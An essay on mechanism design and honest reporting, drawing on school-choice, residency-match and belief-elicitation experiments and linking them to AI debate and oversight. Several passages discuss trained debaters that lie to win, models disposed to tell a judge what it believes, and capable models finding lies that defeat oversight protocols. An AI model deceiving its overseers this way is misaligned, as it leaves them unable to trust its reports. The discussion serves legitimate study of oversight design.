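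An obviously strategy-proof version does exist when the schools' priorities are similar enough. If all the schools rank applicants identically, the designer can go down the ranking and let each applicant choose from the remaining seats. More generally, such a version exists whenever the priorities contain no cycle. A cycle arises when one school ranks a first applicant above a second and the second above a third, while another school ranks the third above the first. Ana's market has one, since North ranks Ben above Ana and Ana above Cal, while South ranks Cal above Ben. Some priorities with cycles still allow an obviously strategy-proof version, and *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof* (2020) examines exactly which ones do. In large markets with random priorities, however, Ashlagi and Gonczarowski find that such a version almost certainly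 doesn't exist.

They suggest that better explanations of deferred acceptance may therefore not prevent misreports, and that designers will need to win applicants' trust. That may be too pessimistic. Their theorem covers only changes to the order and form of the questions, and an applicant who can't compare outcomes case by case on her own might still follow the comparison when it is explained well. Gonczarowski's later menu description, with its hypothetical run that leaves Ana out, is an attempt at such an explanation.

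### Whether people actually respond

Scoring rules can't meet Li's standard. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses 0.49 if she reports 0.7 and the event doesn't happen, but only 0.04 if she reports 0.8 and it does. The worst case for honesty is therefore worse than the best case for exaggeration. This is true of every scoring rule that makes honesty strictly best, because a higher forecast has to score better when the event happens. A designer who uses such a rule has to find out by experiment whether people respond to the incentive as intended.

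Danz and colleagues set two conditions for behavioural incentive compatibility, their experimental standard, and consider both weak. The first is that more information about the incentives should not make people less truthful. The second is that when people choose directly among the payments that different reports would bring, most should choose the payment that is best for them according to theory.

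A designer could check the second condition with an urn that holds seven red balls and three blue ones. Under the Brier score for "red", the loss from reporting 0.7 is 0.09 if the ball drawn is red and 0.49 if it is blue. The loss from reporting 0.6 is 0.16 if red and 0.36 if blue. The expected losses are 0.21 and 0.22. Someone offered these two gambles, with no mention of beliefs, may well prefer the second because its worst loss is smaller. If most people do, the rule will elicit false reports even from people who know the odds exactly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, call this kind of test direct, and contrast it with indirect tests that look at behaviour inside the mechanism. They conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs fail.

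A theorist can check obvious strategy-proofness from the rules alone. An experimental result depends on the particular rules, wording and participants, so it may not carry over to other reporters. A mechanism can also pass one test and fail the other. The winning strategy in chess passes Li's test, but people still miss it. Conversely, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) found the most truth-telling when experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives, which counts against the view that reporters must see the incentive.

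### Designing for particular mistakes

A designer can also expect certain mistakes from reporters and write rules that work despite them. In the level-k model, for example, players misjudge each other. A level-0 player follows some fixed habit, a level-1 player does whatever is best against level-0 players, a level-2 player does whatever is best against level-1 players, and so on. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano asked in *Level-k Mechanism Design* (2019) what a designer can achieve with such players.

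Above level 0, these players read the rules correctly and optimise, and their only mistake is in their beliefs about the other players. As Li points out, theories of this kind predict that only level-0 players will make mistakes in a strategy-proof mechanism. These theories are more useful for protocols whose guarantee holds only in equilibrium, such as debate.

If a win is worth 1, the debater who wrongly believes that its opponent refutes only 30 percent of lies expects 0.6 from honesty and 0.7 from lying. If the designer adds a fine $f$ for each refuted lie, the debater expects $0.7 - 0.3f$ from lying, so it prefers honesty when the fine is above one third. But if it believes the refutation rate is 10 percent, the fine has to exceed 3. The designer therefore needs some idea of how wrong the debater might be. De Clippel and colleagues found that a designer who wants a result to hold whatever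 the level-0 players do must satisfy conditions only slightly weaker than the usual strict incentive constraints. A designer who allows for this kind of mistake must therefore still reward honesty more than lying.

*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) makes almost no assumption about what mistaken players do. Up to $k$ of them may behave in any way, and neither the designer nor the other players know which ones they are. Each remaining player must do best by following her strategy, whatever the faulty players do. Suppose five code reviewers each earn a reward for matching the majority of the other four. If one reviewer is faulty and the rest report honestly, each sound reviewer still faces at least three honest verdicts out of four, so honesty remains her best choice. With two faulty reviewers, she may face a tie, so the scheme tolerates only one fault. A habit of approving everything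 would be just as robust as honest reporting.

Fault tolerance requires enough sound players to outweigh the faulty ones, and a two-player debate has too few. If one debater may be faulty, honesty must be the other's best strategy whatever its opponent does, which is again the condition of strategy-proofness.

A milder approach limits how much players have to think about each other's thinking. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), by Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li, requires only that a player be able to choose well using her beliefs about what the others want and her certainty that they are rational. If a seller names a price and a buyer takes it or leaves it, the seller needs to estimate only what the item is worth to the buyer. If the price is halfway between two sealed offers, the seller has to guess the buyer's offer, which depends on the buyer's guess about the seller's, and so on.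 The first mechanism isn't strategy-proof for the seller, but it is much easier to play well.

### Whether simple rules are best for confused reporters

Jiangtao Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, accept that many people can't work out their best strategy, but deny that the designer should therefore choose a mechanism simple enough for them to do so. A confusing mechanism may serve the designer's goals better, whatever the confused people do.

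In their main example, a platform earns a fee of 1/3, paid by the buyer, whenever two traders exchange an asset. Trader A values it at 0 or 2/3, and trader B at 1/3 or 1. Under the best obviously strategy-proof mechanism, the platform asks A whether she will sell at a price of 0. If she refuses, the platform asks B whether he will sell at 1/3. Both refuse, and no trade occurs, only when both have their higher values. The probability of this is 2/5, so the platform expects to earn 1/5.

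Now the platform adds a third question, asking A whether she will sell at 2/3. If A values the asset at 0, she no longer has an obvious choice. She can sell at once and gain nothing, or she can refuse and hope to sell later for a profit of 2/3. If she refuses, she risks B selling to her first, in which case she pays 2/3, including the fee, for something worthless to her. Li and Dworczak make no prediction about what she will do. Her choice doesn't affect the platform, because trade takes place and the platform earns 1/3 either way.

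The argument is sound, but its measure of success is the designer's payoff. The platform earns more partly because it no longer needs A's first answer to be truthful. An overseer who wants to know A's value learns less from a refusal, since either type could now refuse.

Some of their other examples require unrealistically confused reporters. In one, a seller adds a bet on a biased coin that almost always lands tails. The buyer wins a large sum on heads and loses the same sum on tails. A buyer who only compares best and worst cases can't rule the bet out, so the seller might gain from offering it and can't lose. Li and Dworczak concede that this may seem unlikely to work in practice. A more plausible addition lets bidders in a clock auction jump ahead of the current price. At a price of 12, our bidder could jump to 25, which might win her a profit of 5, whereas waiting might win her nothing.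 If she thought case by case, she would see that jumping never helps. Li and Dworczak propose an experiment to compare clock auctions with and without jumps.

They also find settings where a confusing mechanism has no guaranteed advantage over a simple one. In a standard single-item auction, for example, no confusing mechanism is certain to earn the seller more than the best obviously strategy-proof one, provided each bidder can see that at least one strategy is better than not taking part.

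Their voting example is the most relevant to an overseer. Two people must choose among three options, and the designer cares most about whoever ends up worse off. The best obviously strategy-proof mechanism makes one voter a dictator. In the alternative, the first voter picks a menu, which can be $a$ alone, $b$ alone, or $a$ and $c$ together, and the second voter picks from that menu. The first voter has an obvious choice under five of her six possible rankings. Only a voter who ranks $c$ first, $b$ second and $a$ last is confused, because she must choose between a certain second-best and a gamble on her best and worst options. The designer does better whichever menu this voter picks, because the second voter's preferences now count. An overseer might similarly accept unreliable reports from one kind of reporter in exchange for information that no obviously strategy-proof protocol would use.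 She would have to be confident that such reporters are rare, or that their mistakes do little damage to her decision.

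## The view that honest reports come from dispositions rather than incentives

The first two views differ on whether a reporter has to see the incentive, but in both, the incentive causes honest reports. A third view is that honest reports may come from the reporter's dispositions instead. People often report honestly out of habit, because they dislike lying, or because they can't think of a lie that would help, and they may carry on when the rules reward something else. If so, incentive compatibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for honest reports, since reporters with honest habits don't need it and reporters with other habits will misreport anyway.

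Counting truthful reports under a strategy-proof mechanism can't show whether they come from dispositions or incentives. Suppose Ana prefers North to South and South to East. Under deferred acceptance, she does best by listing the schools in that order. She may submit that list because she worked out that no other list could help her, or simply because the form asked for her preferences. An experimenter who counts truthful lists will credit the incentive in both cases. To separate the explanations, the experimenter needs rules under which the honest list differs from the best one.

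### Reversing the incentive

Guillen and Veszteg (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, created such rules mainly by replacing "highest" with "lowest" in the instructions for deferred acceptance. Their reversed mechanism sends an applicant's first proposal to the school at the bottom of her list and then works upwards, so she does best by submitting her preferences in reverse order, whatever the other applicants do. Guillen and Veszteg reversed top trading cycles in the same way. In theory, each reversed mechanism produces the same assignment as the original.

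The participants were 209 students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Each faced one of the four mechanisms and submitted a single list of four schools, competing against three computer players. A place at the favourite school paid 1,000 yen and a place at the least favourite paid 50. Each student had priority at her second-favourite school, which tempted her to put that school first.

| Mechanism | Submitted the true ranking | Played the best strategy |
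|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 68% | 68% |
| Reversed deferred acceptance | 31% | 16% |
| Top trading cycles | 46% | 46% |
| Reversed top trading cycles | 22% | 26% |

Under reversed deferred acceptance, almost a third of the students told the truth even though it got them their second choice, worth 500 yen, instead of their first. Guillen and Veszteg infer that a similar share would have told the truth by default under the original mechanism, whatever it rewarded. On that reasoning, default honesty accounts for about half of the truthful lists under each standard mechanism.

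Under deferred acceptance, 68% of students were truthful. Results from the reversed version suggest that about 31 of those percentage points came from default honesty and 16 from people who would have found the best strategy anyway. That leaves some 21 points unexplained, though the subtraction is rough because different students faced each mechanism. Some of the remainder may be people who could follow the usual procedure but were confused by the reversed one. Students passed a quiz on the reversed version about as often as on the original (71% against 64%), but the quiz tested whether they could carry out the procedure, not whether they could see which list was best. Others may have assumed that they should put their favourite first on any form that asks for a ranking. The results from the reversed mechanisms may therefore underestimate how many people understood the standard ones.

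The questionnaire after the experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Guillen and Veszteg asked students whether they would reconsider their choice if they knew each computer player's favourite school. That information is irrelevant under all four mechanisms, yet 61% said yes, including almost half of those who had played the best strategy. Only 14 of the 209 students both played the best strategy and answered all three questions about it as theory predicts. In the published version, Guillen and Veszteg (2020) estimate from the reversed mechanisms that 14–31% of participants behaved consistently with rational play, and argue that most of these people also lacked a basic understanding of the incentives.

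### Honesty without strategy-proofness

If much of the honesty comes from habit, participants could keep reporting honestly under a mechanism that is not strategy-proof. Economists have tested this with a variant of deferred acceptance that fixes a weakness of the standard version, which can leave applicants with places they would happily swap.

As in the earlier example, Ana and Ben rank North, South, East, and Cal ranks South, North, East. But now North gives priority to Cal, then Ana, then Ben, and South gives priority to Ana, then Ben, then Cal. North first keeps Ana and rejects Ben, who applies to South and displaces Cal. Cal then displaces Ana at North, Ana displaces Ben at South, and Ben ends up at East. Ben's application to South gained him nothing, but it left Ana at South and Cal at North, although each would prefer the other's place.

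In efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, applicants say beforehand whether they will waive priorities that turn out not to help them. If Ben agrees, the procedure deletes South from his list and starts again. Ana now gets North, Cal gets South, and Ben still gets East.

The adjusted mechanism isn't strategy-proof, because an applicant can sometimes gain by pretending to like a school she doesn't want. Her application there can set off a chain of rejections that pushes a rival out of a school she does want. The procedure then treats the rival's application as pointless and, if he has consented, deletes it and lets her in. To plan this, she needs to know a lot about everyone else's lists and priorities.

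*School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) reports the first experiment on this mechanism. Groups of five participants ranked five schools in each of twenty rounds. They knew everyone's preferences and priorities and received no advice on how to report. The 2022 working paper reports that, in the main market, 67% of the lists were truthful under the adjusted mechanism and 44% under ordinary deferred acceptance.

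Nobody could gain by misreporting under either mechanism in that market, so the gap doesn't show that people were honest against their own interest. Cerrone and colleagues later added two markets in which some participants could gain by lying under the adjusted mechanism, and again found more truthful reports under that mechanism than under the original. This is better evidence, although at most two of the five roles in each market had a reason to misreport.

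Cerrone and colleagues suggest that complexity may help, because participants who can't see how to beat a complicated procedure may fall back on the truth, whereas ordinary deferred acceptance looks simple enough to game. A defender of incentives could reply that honesty made little difference to participants' earnings under ordinary deferred acceptance and more under the adjusted mechanism, so perhaps they were responding to a stronger incentive. But honesty paid best in a variant that imposed the waiver on everyone, and only 62% of lists were truthful there, compared with 71% when participants could choose whether to consent. The strength of the incentive can't explain that difference. Cerrone and colleagues speculate that people who have lost one choice try to exert influence through the other.

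The advantage of the adjusted mechanism may not carry over to other settings. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents around Colchester, England. The parents competed in groups of 18 for places at seven schools, submitted one list each, and could earn £55 for a first choice. Only 26% submitted their true ranking under deferred acceptance and 29% under the adjusted mechanism, a difference that could easily be chance. 23% did so under a third mechanism, which ignores priorities and places people as high on their lists as possible on average.

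Strategy-proofness again had no visible effect on honesty, as the dispositional view predicts. But the parents didn't tell the truth by default, although nearly nine in ten passed a quiz on the rules. They tended to demote schools that seemed out of reach or to promote popular ones, at similar rates under all three mechanisms, so they seem to have been disposed to strategise.

The design may have encouraged them. For each school, parents saw how many competitors had priority over them and how many wanted it most, which could lead them to think about their chances of getting in. To count as truthful, they also had to reproduce a ranking of seven schools exactly, compared with five in the earlier experiment. Whatever the reason, a designer can't assume that people who don't respond to the incentive will be honest.

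### Lies that are hard to find

Some parents under the adjusted mechanism could have gained by lying. A parent in one role, for example, could have got their second choice instead of their third by submitting a particular false list. Nobody found such a lie, and Freer and colleagues calculate that 27% of the parents made themselves worse off by misreporting, compared with 13% under ordinary deferred acceptance. Under the third mechanism, 6% gained from misreporting and 41% lost.

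Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, model persuasion by speakers with this kind of limitation. A listener wants to grant a request only to speakers with certain characteristics. He announces a set of conditions and commits to accepting anyone whose stated profile meets them. The speaker may state a false profile, but his ability to find one that meets the conditions depends on his true profile and on their content and wording. Glazer and Rubinstein characterise when the listener can write conditions that produce the decisions he wants.

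The wording matters because a set of conditions can guide a liar in the wrong direction. Suppose an archive will store a research project only if its data, code and protocol are all public or all private. If it says so plainly, a researcher with public data and private code and protocol will know at once what to claim. Instead, the archive could publish six rules:

- If the data is public and the protocol is private, the code must be public.
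- If the code is public and the protocol is private, the data must be private.
- If the data is private and the code is public, the protocol must be public.
- If the data is private and the protocol is public, the code must be private.
- If the code is private and the protocol is public, the data must be public.
- If the data is public and the code is private, the protocol must be private.

The researcher's true profile breaks the first rule, so he claims that his code is public. That breaks the second rule, so he claims that his data is private, which breaks the third. If he repairs one broken rule at a time, he returns to his true profile after six changes, having passed through every unacceptable combination and neither acceptable one. Someone whose materials are all public says so and gets in. A researcher who read the rules together would notice that "all public" satisfies every one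 of them.

Glazer and Rubinstein extended the idea in *Complex Questionnaires* (2014), where the listener can make a questionnaire as complicated as he likes and the speaker can detect only simple patterns in the acceptable answers. They show that the listener can respond correctly to honest speakers while keeping a cheat's chance of success close to zero. A speaker with unlimited reasoning would lie successfully, so honesty isn't the best strategy in the usual sense.

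These models concern the listener's decisions more than the speaker's honesty. The researcher who goes round in circles still submits false claims, even though none of them gets him admitted. That may satisfy an overseer who only needs to accept or reject, but it doesn't help one who wants to learn the truth from those she rejects.

### The dislike of lying

People also tell the truth when a profitable lie is obvious. In a common experiment, a participant rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can check an individual roll, but the experimenter can compare a group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

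If the payment were a dollar per point, honest participants would earn \$3.50 on average, and participants who cared only about money would all report a six and earn \$6. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined data from 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants, and found that people gave up about three quarters of the potential gain from lying. In this example, they would earn about \$4.10 on average.

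This is the clearest evidence that honest reports don't require an incentive-compatible mechanism, because people don't tell most of the lies that the mechanism pays for. Abeler and colleagues then compared several explanations in new experiments. Their results favoured a combination of two motives, a preference for being honest and one for being seen as honest. The second motive is partly an incentive, though the designer didn't write it into the payments. It can also distort reports, since a person who really rolled a six may worry about looking like a liar.

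It is less clear how far this carries over to mechanisms. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that a wish to see oneself as honest may have motivated some of their participants. But people may not think a ranking of schools can be a lie. A parent who leaves out a school she can't get into may think she is filling in the form sensibly. If so, dislike of lying will do more to keep reports truthful in a protocol where people report a die roll than in one where they submit a list.

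### What reward does to a model

Training gives AI systems dispositions that they bring to an oversight protocol. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it's a mistake to assume a trained model must want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, whether or not the model represents or pursues reward. Turner allows that a model could come to want reward, but thinks this would need a specific explanation and shouldn't be the default assumption.

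People who think a correct incentive is enough are reassured that training can correct a debater whose beliefs are false. Turner's argument concerns the disposition this training produces. Suppose honest answers win more often, and training makes the debater honest. It may now be disposed to say what the evidence supports, or it may equally be disposed to say whatever will win. As long as honesty wins, the two dispositions produce the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the rewards can't favour one over the other.

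If a new judge is easier to fool, the first debater stays honest even though lying would now be rewarded, and the second starts to lie. If the new judge is harder to fool, both are honest, and an overseer can't tell which one she has. An economist who counts truthful lists under deferred acceptance has the same problem. In both cases, the informative test would be to reverse the incentive so that it rewards lying.

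If Turner is right, a developer can't rely on rules that reward honesty to make a finished model report honestly, because the model may not be seeking reward at all. The developer has to train the model to be honest. Even then, honest behaviour during training doesn't establish that the model learned honesty.

### Whether honest dispositions last

One objection is that people are honest by default only when they haven't thought very hard, and will stop being so as they become more skilled or have more to gain. Some evidence supports the part about skill. Freer and colleagues gave their participants puzzles from a standard test of abstract reasoning, and each additional correct answer in a set of twelve was associated with roughly 10% lower odds of a truthful list. The better puzzle-solvers didn't benefit from this, so skill seems to make people try to game a mechanism well before it enables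 them to succeed. Under the adjusted mechanism they even tended to end up at worse schools, although that result weakened when Freer and colleagues used scores from a longer version of the test.

Experience may have a similar effect. Under the mechanisms Cerrone and colleagues tested, truth-telling dropped sharply in the first few rounds and then levelled off. Some people evidently started out truthful and then stopped, but most of the truth-telling lasted through twenty rounds.

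The evidence on stakes gives the objection less support. Freer and colleagues also ran deferred acceptance with students. When a first choice paid £55, 26% were truthful, compared with 18% when it paid half as much. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it goes against the objection. Abeler and colleagues also found that larger payments made little difference to how much people lied about dice rolls. But a few tens of pounds is very little next to a child's schooling, so these experiments can't rule out that people become less honest when much more is at stake.

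For AI oversight, skill is probably the more serious problem. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener is safe only while he can design conditions faster than the speaker can see through them. A protocol that relies on a model's failure to find the profitable lie will stop working once the model is capable enough to find it, whereas a real dislike of lying wouldn't fail for that reason. The overseer may not notice when the protocol stops working, because a successful lie looks like an acceptable answer.

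Another reply is that incentives are a major cause of dispositions. The bidder who never opens with her top price learned that habit at flea markets, where it saved her money. Parents who demote schools that seem out of reach may be using a rule that works wherever wasting a first choice hurts a child's chances. The link is more direct for a model because, on Turner's own account, reward shapes its dispositions. A designer could therefore accept his whole argument and still want to use an incentive-compatible protocol during training, where it would at least avoid rewarding lies.

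This reply is convincing, but it reduces the guarantee to a claim about which behaviour was best rewarded while the reporter's habits were forming, rather than about how the reporter will respond to the current rules. Those habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, as they did for the students in Tokyo who gave up 500 yen by ranking their favourite school first. An overseer would welcome this persistence in a model that had learned to be honest, but a model that had learned to tell its judge what the judge already believed would also keep doing so, even under rules that made honesty the better strategy.

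## Do people misreport because they misunderstand the rules?

Surveys and admissions records suggest that people applying for jobs or degrees misreport nearly as often as participants in the experiments described so far, even though applicants have weeks to think, can ask for advice and have far more to lose. Most of the experiments offered small prizes for a few minutes' work.

### Misreports with careers at stake

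Alex Rees-Jones surveyed applicants after the American residency match, and 17 percent said they had submitted a list that didn't reflect their true preferences. Li compares this with an experiment by Rees-Jones and Skowronek, in which medical students who had just gone through the match used the same algorithm for money. Of these students, 23 percent submitted a false list.

The survey's 17 percent figure is hard to interpret. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, note that only 5 percent of Rees-Jones's 579 respondents gave strategic reasons. The other 12 percent mentioned something else, such as family or location, or said they had made a mistake. A student who ranks a hospital first because her partner works nearby has probably reported what she wants, even if she thinks of another hospital as her "true" favourite.

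### A list that must be false

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a list is false, because they don't know what the applicant wants. If Ana ranks South above North, she may prefer South. Hassidim and colleagues found a market where this problem largely disappears. Since 2014, applicants for graduate degrees in psychology in Israel have used a version of deferred acceptance that lets them rank the same program twice, once with a scholarship and once without. An applicant can then rank program A with a scholarship above program B, and program B above program A without one.

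Almost everybody would rather attend program A with a scholarship than without one. For master's students, the scholarships ranged from about \$2,000 to \$23,000 a year. They came with no conditions and counted as an honour, and the departments never saw the applicants' lists. So an applicant's list is false if she ranks A without funding above A with funding, or lists only A without funding, however she compares A with other programs. Because the mechanism is strategy-proof, she can't expect to do better with that list than with an honest one, whatever she believes about the other applicants. Economists call such a choice dominated, meaning that some alternative is never worse and is sometimes better.

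In 2014 and 2015, applicants submitted 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a program that also offered funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5 percent) failed the test, about half by leaving out the funded place and about half by ranking it below the unfunded one. The applicants all had, or were about to have, a degree in psychology. The ranking website was open for two weeks, every letter and email told them that a false list could only hurt them, and a pop-up alert appeared if they listed only some of a program's places. Li reports that Shorrer and Sóvágó found the same behaviour in Hungarian undergraduate admissions, where the scholarships were worth thousands of euros.

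The test detects only one kind of misreport. An applicant who puts her second-favourite program first passes it, so the real share of false lists was probably higher. The test also relies on everyone wanting the money, so Hassidim and colleagues tried a weaker assumption, that an applicant might dislike scholarships for some private reason but would then dislike them at every program. Of the 289 lists that included more than one program with both funded and unfunded places, 24 still ranked the funded place higher at one program but not at another.

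Surveys that ask people whether they told the truth probably find too few misreports. Hassidim and colleagues phoned applicants after the 2015 match and reached 53 who, according to these records, had failed the test. Only 29 of them said they had submitted such a list. Of the 230 others, 12 wrongly said they had.

### Mistaking one price rule for another

The Israeli test shows that a list is false but not why the applicant submitted it. Laboratory experiments can provide better evidence about the reason, because experimenters can set what something is worth to a subject and then change how they present the rules.

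Suppose an experimenter hands a subject a card and promises to redeem it for \$2. She asks for the lowest price at which he would sell it, then draws a random price between \$0 and \$6. If the draw is at least as high as his asking price, he sells the card at the drawn price. Otherwise he keeps the card and gets his \$2. This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which economists widely use to measure how much people value things. It works like a second-price auction for sellers. The asking price determines whether the subject sells, but not what he receives if he does, so he does best by asking for \$2.

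Cason and Plott used a task of this type in the experiment that failed to recover a known preference. Their subjects' mistakes were systematic and looked like those of people who believe they are in a first-price auction and will receive whatever price they ask for. Some subjects said they should be paid their asking price. Under that rule, asking for \$2 in the card example would bring no profit, and the best asking price would be \$4, halfway between the card's value and the highest possible draw. Under the actual rule, a subject who asks for \$4 earns \$3.00 on average, compared with \$3.33 for an honest one.

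An economist who didn't know about the \$2 would infer from the answer that the card was worth \$4 to its owner. She might then look for a psychological theory of why people overvalue their possessions. Cason and Plott concluded that choices can't count as evidence of preferences without further checks, because the chooser may have misunderstood the task.

Their specific diagnosis, that people mistake the task for a first-price auction, is less well supported. If it were right, people should behave as they would in a real first-price auction. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly reproduced the original results, but their further tests comparing the two tasks didn't fit this explanation. Their subjects clearly got the task wrong, though perhaps not by confusing it with a first-price auction. This matters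 to a designer who hopes to use the instructions to correct a specific misunderstanding.

Martin and Muñoz-Rodriguez (2019), in *Misperceiving Mechanisms*, allow for partial confusion. In their model, a person has an imperfect idea of which rule applies, and improving it takes effort. In the card example, someone who considers the two rules equally likely should ask for \$3.33. If he sees only a 20 percent chance of receiving his own asking price, he should ask for \$2.67. Making the real rule easier to understand should therefore bring asking prices down towards \$2.

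To test this, Martin and Muñoz-Rodriguez kept the rules the same and changed how they displayed them. The new display showed what each choice would earn in each contingency, and subjects made smaller mistakes. Explanations based on what people want don't predict this improvement. Someone who asks too much because he is attached to the card, hates a bad deal or always tries to sell high should ask just as much with either display. This is the best evidence here that some people misreport because they can't see the incentive.

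In *Cognitive costs and misperceived incentives* (2022), the same two economists compared making the incentive easier to understand with making it more valuable to understand. Both seemed to reduce mistakes, but making it easier to understand helped more, about as much as practice with feedback.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain every strange answer. Sellers typically ask more for an item than buyers will pay for it, and Cason and Plott showed that misreading the rules can produce patterns like this. *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary* describes an experiment that could identify which subjects understood the incentives. As the title indicates, the gap between the two prices doesn't depend on misunderstanding. Some people understand the rules and truthfully report a valuation that economists find odd.

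### Disappointment, distrust and mistakes that cost nothing

A person may also understand the rules and still have a reason to submit a false list. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, suggest that some apparent mistakes are partly intentional. They assume that people judge an outcome against what they expected, and feel a disappointment more strongly than an equally large pleasant surprise. Ranking a long shot first raises an applicant's hopes, so she may rank it lower to avoid being disappointed.

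Suppose that Ana's favourite school is worth $v$ more to her than her second choice, which is certain to take her, and that she has a chance $p$ of getting into the favourite. A standard model of loss aversion gives the value of ranking the favourite first as

$$pv + \eta\, p(1-p)v - \eta\lambda\, p(1-p)v$$

The first term is the ordinary expected gain. The second is her pleasure at getting in when she might not have, and the third is her disappointment at missing out when she might have got in. The parameter $\eta$ measures how much she cares about these feelings, and $\lambda$ measures how much more heavily she weighs disappointment than pleasure.

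If $v = 100$, $\eta = 1$, $\lambda = 2.5$ and her chance of getting in is 10 percent, the three terms are 10, 9 and −22.5, so ranking the favourite first makes her worse off by 3.5. If her chance is 50 percent, it makes her better off by 12.5. She breaks even at one third, and below that she should hide her preference. If her loss aversion were weak enough, she would always rank honestly. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) notes that people prefer a dominated gamble only when their loss aversion is strong enough.

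In this example Ana has no false belief about how her list affects which school she gets. The designer proved that honesty gets her the best available place, but Ana also cares about how she feels when the results arrive. Dreyfuss and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which people chose prizes in a random order of priority. A model with loss aversion, at levels that would explain ordinary caution about risk, fitted the choices better than a model without it. *Modeling reputation-based behavioral biases in school choice* (2024) proposes a related motive: students mind being rejected by a school as well as not attending it.

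Others understand the official explanation but don't believe it. Hassidim and colleagues quote a report on school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where many parents had heard that they should list schools in their true order of preference. Most of them didn't trust this advice and instead used strategies that suited their own, inaccurate ideas of how the match worked.

The last possibility, which underlies robust equilibrium, is that people are careless when they have almost nothing to lose. The Israeli data give this some support. Hassidim and colleagues counted repeat applicants once, which left 130 false lists. In each list, they moved the funded place to just above the unfunded one, then reran the match. Only 3 applicants would have gained a scholarship, or 10 if the funded place was moved to the top of the list. At least 120 of the 130 applicants therefore lost no scholarship by misreporting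 in this way.

### Which explanation fits

In Israel, some applicants left the funded place in a program off their lists, and some ranked it below the unfunded place. An applicant might leave it out because she thinks she has no chance of a scholarship or finds long lists tiresome, but neither reason explains ranking it below the unfunded place. Of the 652 lists that included both versions of a program, 73 (11.2 percent) ranked the funded one lower. Applicants who hadn't read the website's answers to common questions were more likely to do this, which suggests that at least some of them didn't understand the mechanism.

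The applicants' own explanations also fit this. When Hassidim and colleagues asked them why they had ranked the places that way, the most common answers were that their chances were slim and that they wanted to improve their odds of admission. The second answer reflects a misunderstanding of the rules, because ranking the funded place first can't reduce an applicant's chance of getting the unfunded one. But graduates who get into a clinical psychology program can expect a good career, and without admission they have no profession. If an applicant believes that giving up a scholarship will raise her chances of getting in even slightly, it makes sense for her to give it up.

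Only three applicants blamed misunderstanding or mistrust. This is weak evidence against misunderstanding, since people who have misunderstood a rule rarely know it, but better evidence against mistrust, which people should be able to recognise in themselves. An anonymous survey after the 2014 match found a similar lack of understanding. Eighteen percent said there was an advantage in ranking programs more likely to admit them, although the question reminded them of the official advice, and most of them couldn't say what the advantage was. Another 21 percent correctly said there was no advantage but couldn't explain why.

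Hassidim and colleagues can't completely rule out loss aversion, but they find it implausible because the survey answers didn't support it. Those answers are not a strong test, since an applicant who wants to protect herself from disappointment may well say only that her chances were slim. Chen, Katušcák and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation more directly in *Do People Misreport in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms to Avoid Disappointment?* They gave subjects a task with only two possible outcomes, simple enough that nobody should misread the rules, and varied whether disappointment could affect the ranking. Disappointment had a small and only marginally significant effect in the expected direction. The article on the experiment, *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?*, concludes that disappointment contributes little to false rankings.

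This result deserves more weight than the better fit that Dreyfuss and colleagues found for loss aversion. They compared models with and without loss aversion, but confused participants who avoid long shots could produce much the same data as ones who fear disappointment. Still, two possible outcomes in a laboratory may raise less hope than a real list of schools, so disappointment could matter more to families than it did to these subjects.

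If people misreport mainly because mistakes lose them little money, they should stop when much more money is at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this by giving 1,236 college students in Nairobi four problems that people often get wrong. One required thinking through separate contingencies, as bidding in a second-price auction does. Some students received no payment for correct answers, some received the usual laboratory payments, and some could earn very large sums. The very high stakes made students take 40 percent longer to respond but improved their answers only slightly or not at all.

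Some misreports are expensive: the Israeli applicants who lost a scholarship gave up at least \$2,050 a year. People lose little from most of these mistakes, which probably helps explain why so many keep making them. But it doesn't explain why some applicants think misreporting will improve their odds of admission.

Misunderstanding therefore seems to be the main cause of these false lists, as Hassidim and colleagues believe. The evidence is strongest where an experimenter changed only how the rules were presented and mistakes became smaller. It is weaker for real admissions, where researchers have to infer the cause from lists and interviews.

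### Who misreports

Weaker applicants misreport more often. In Israel, about 37 percent of applicants whom no program found acceptable failed the scholarship test, compared with 16 percent of the others. Among applicants who scored above the median on the admissions exam, those with higher scores failed less often. *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?* (2017), a review of evidence from several countries, finds that people who misreport tend to have lower cognitive ability and to expect stronger competition.

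The American residency match shows a similar pattern. In the program's 2015 survey of applicants, 5 percent of final-year students at American medical schools said they had ranked hospitals by their likelihood of getting in, compared with 17 percent of independent applicants, a generally weaker group that includes graduates of foreign medical schools.

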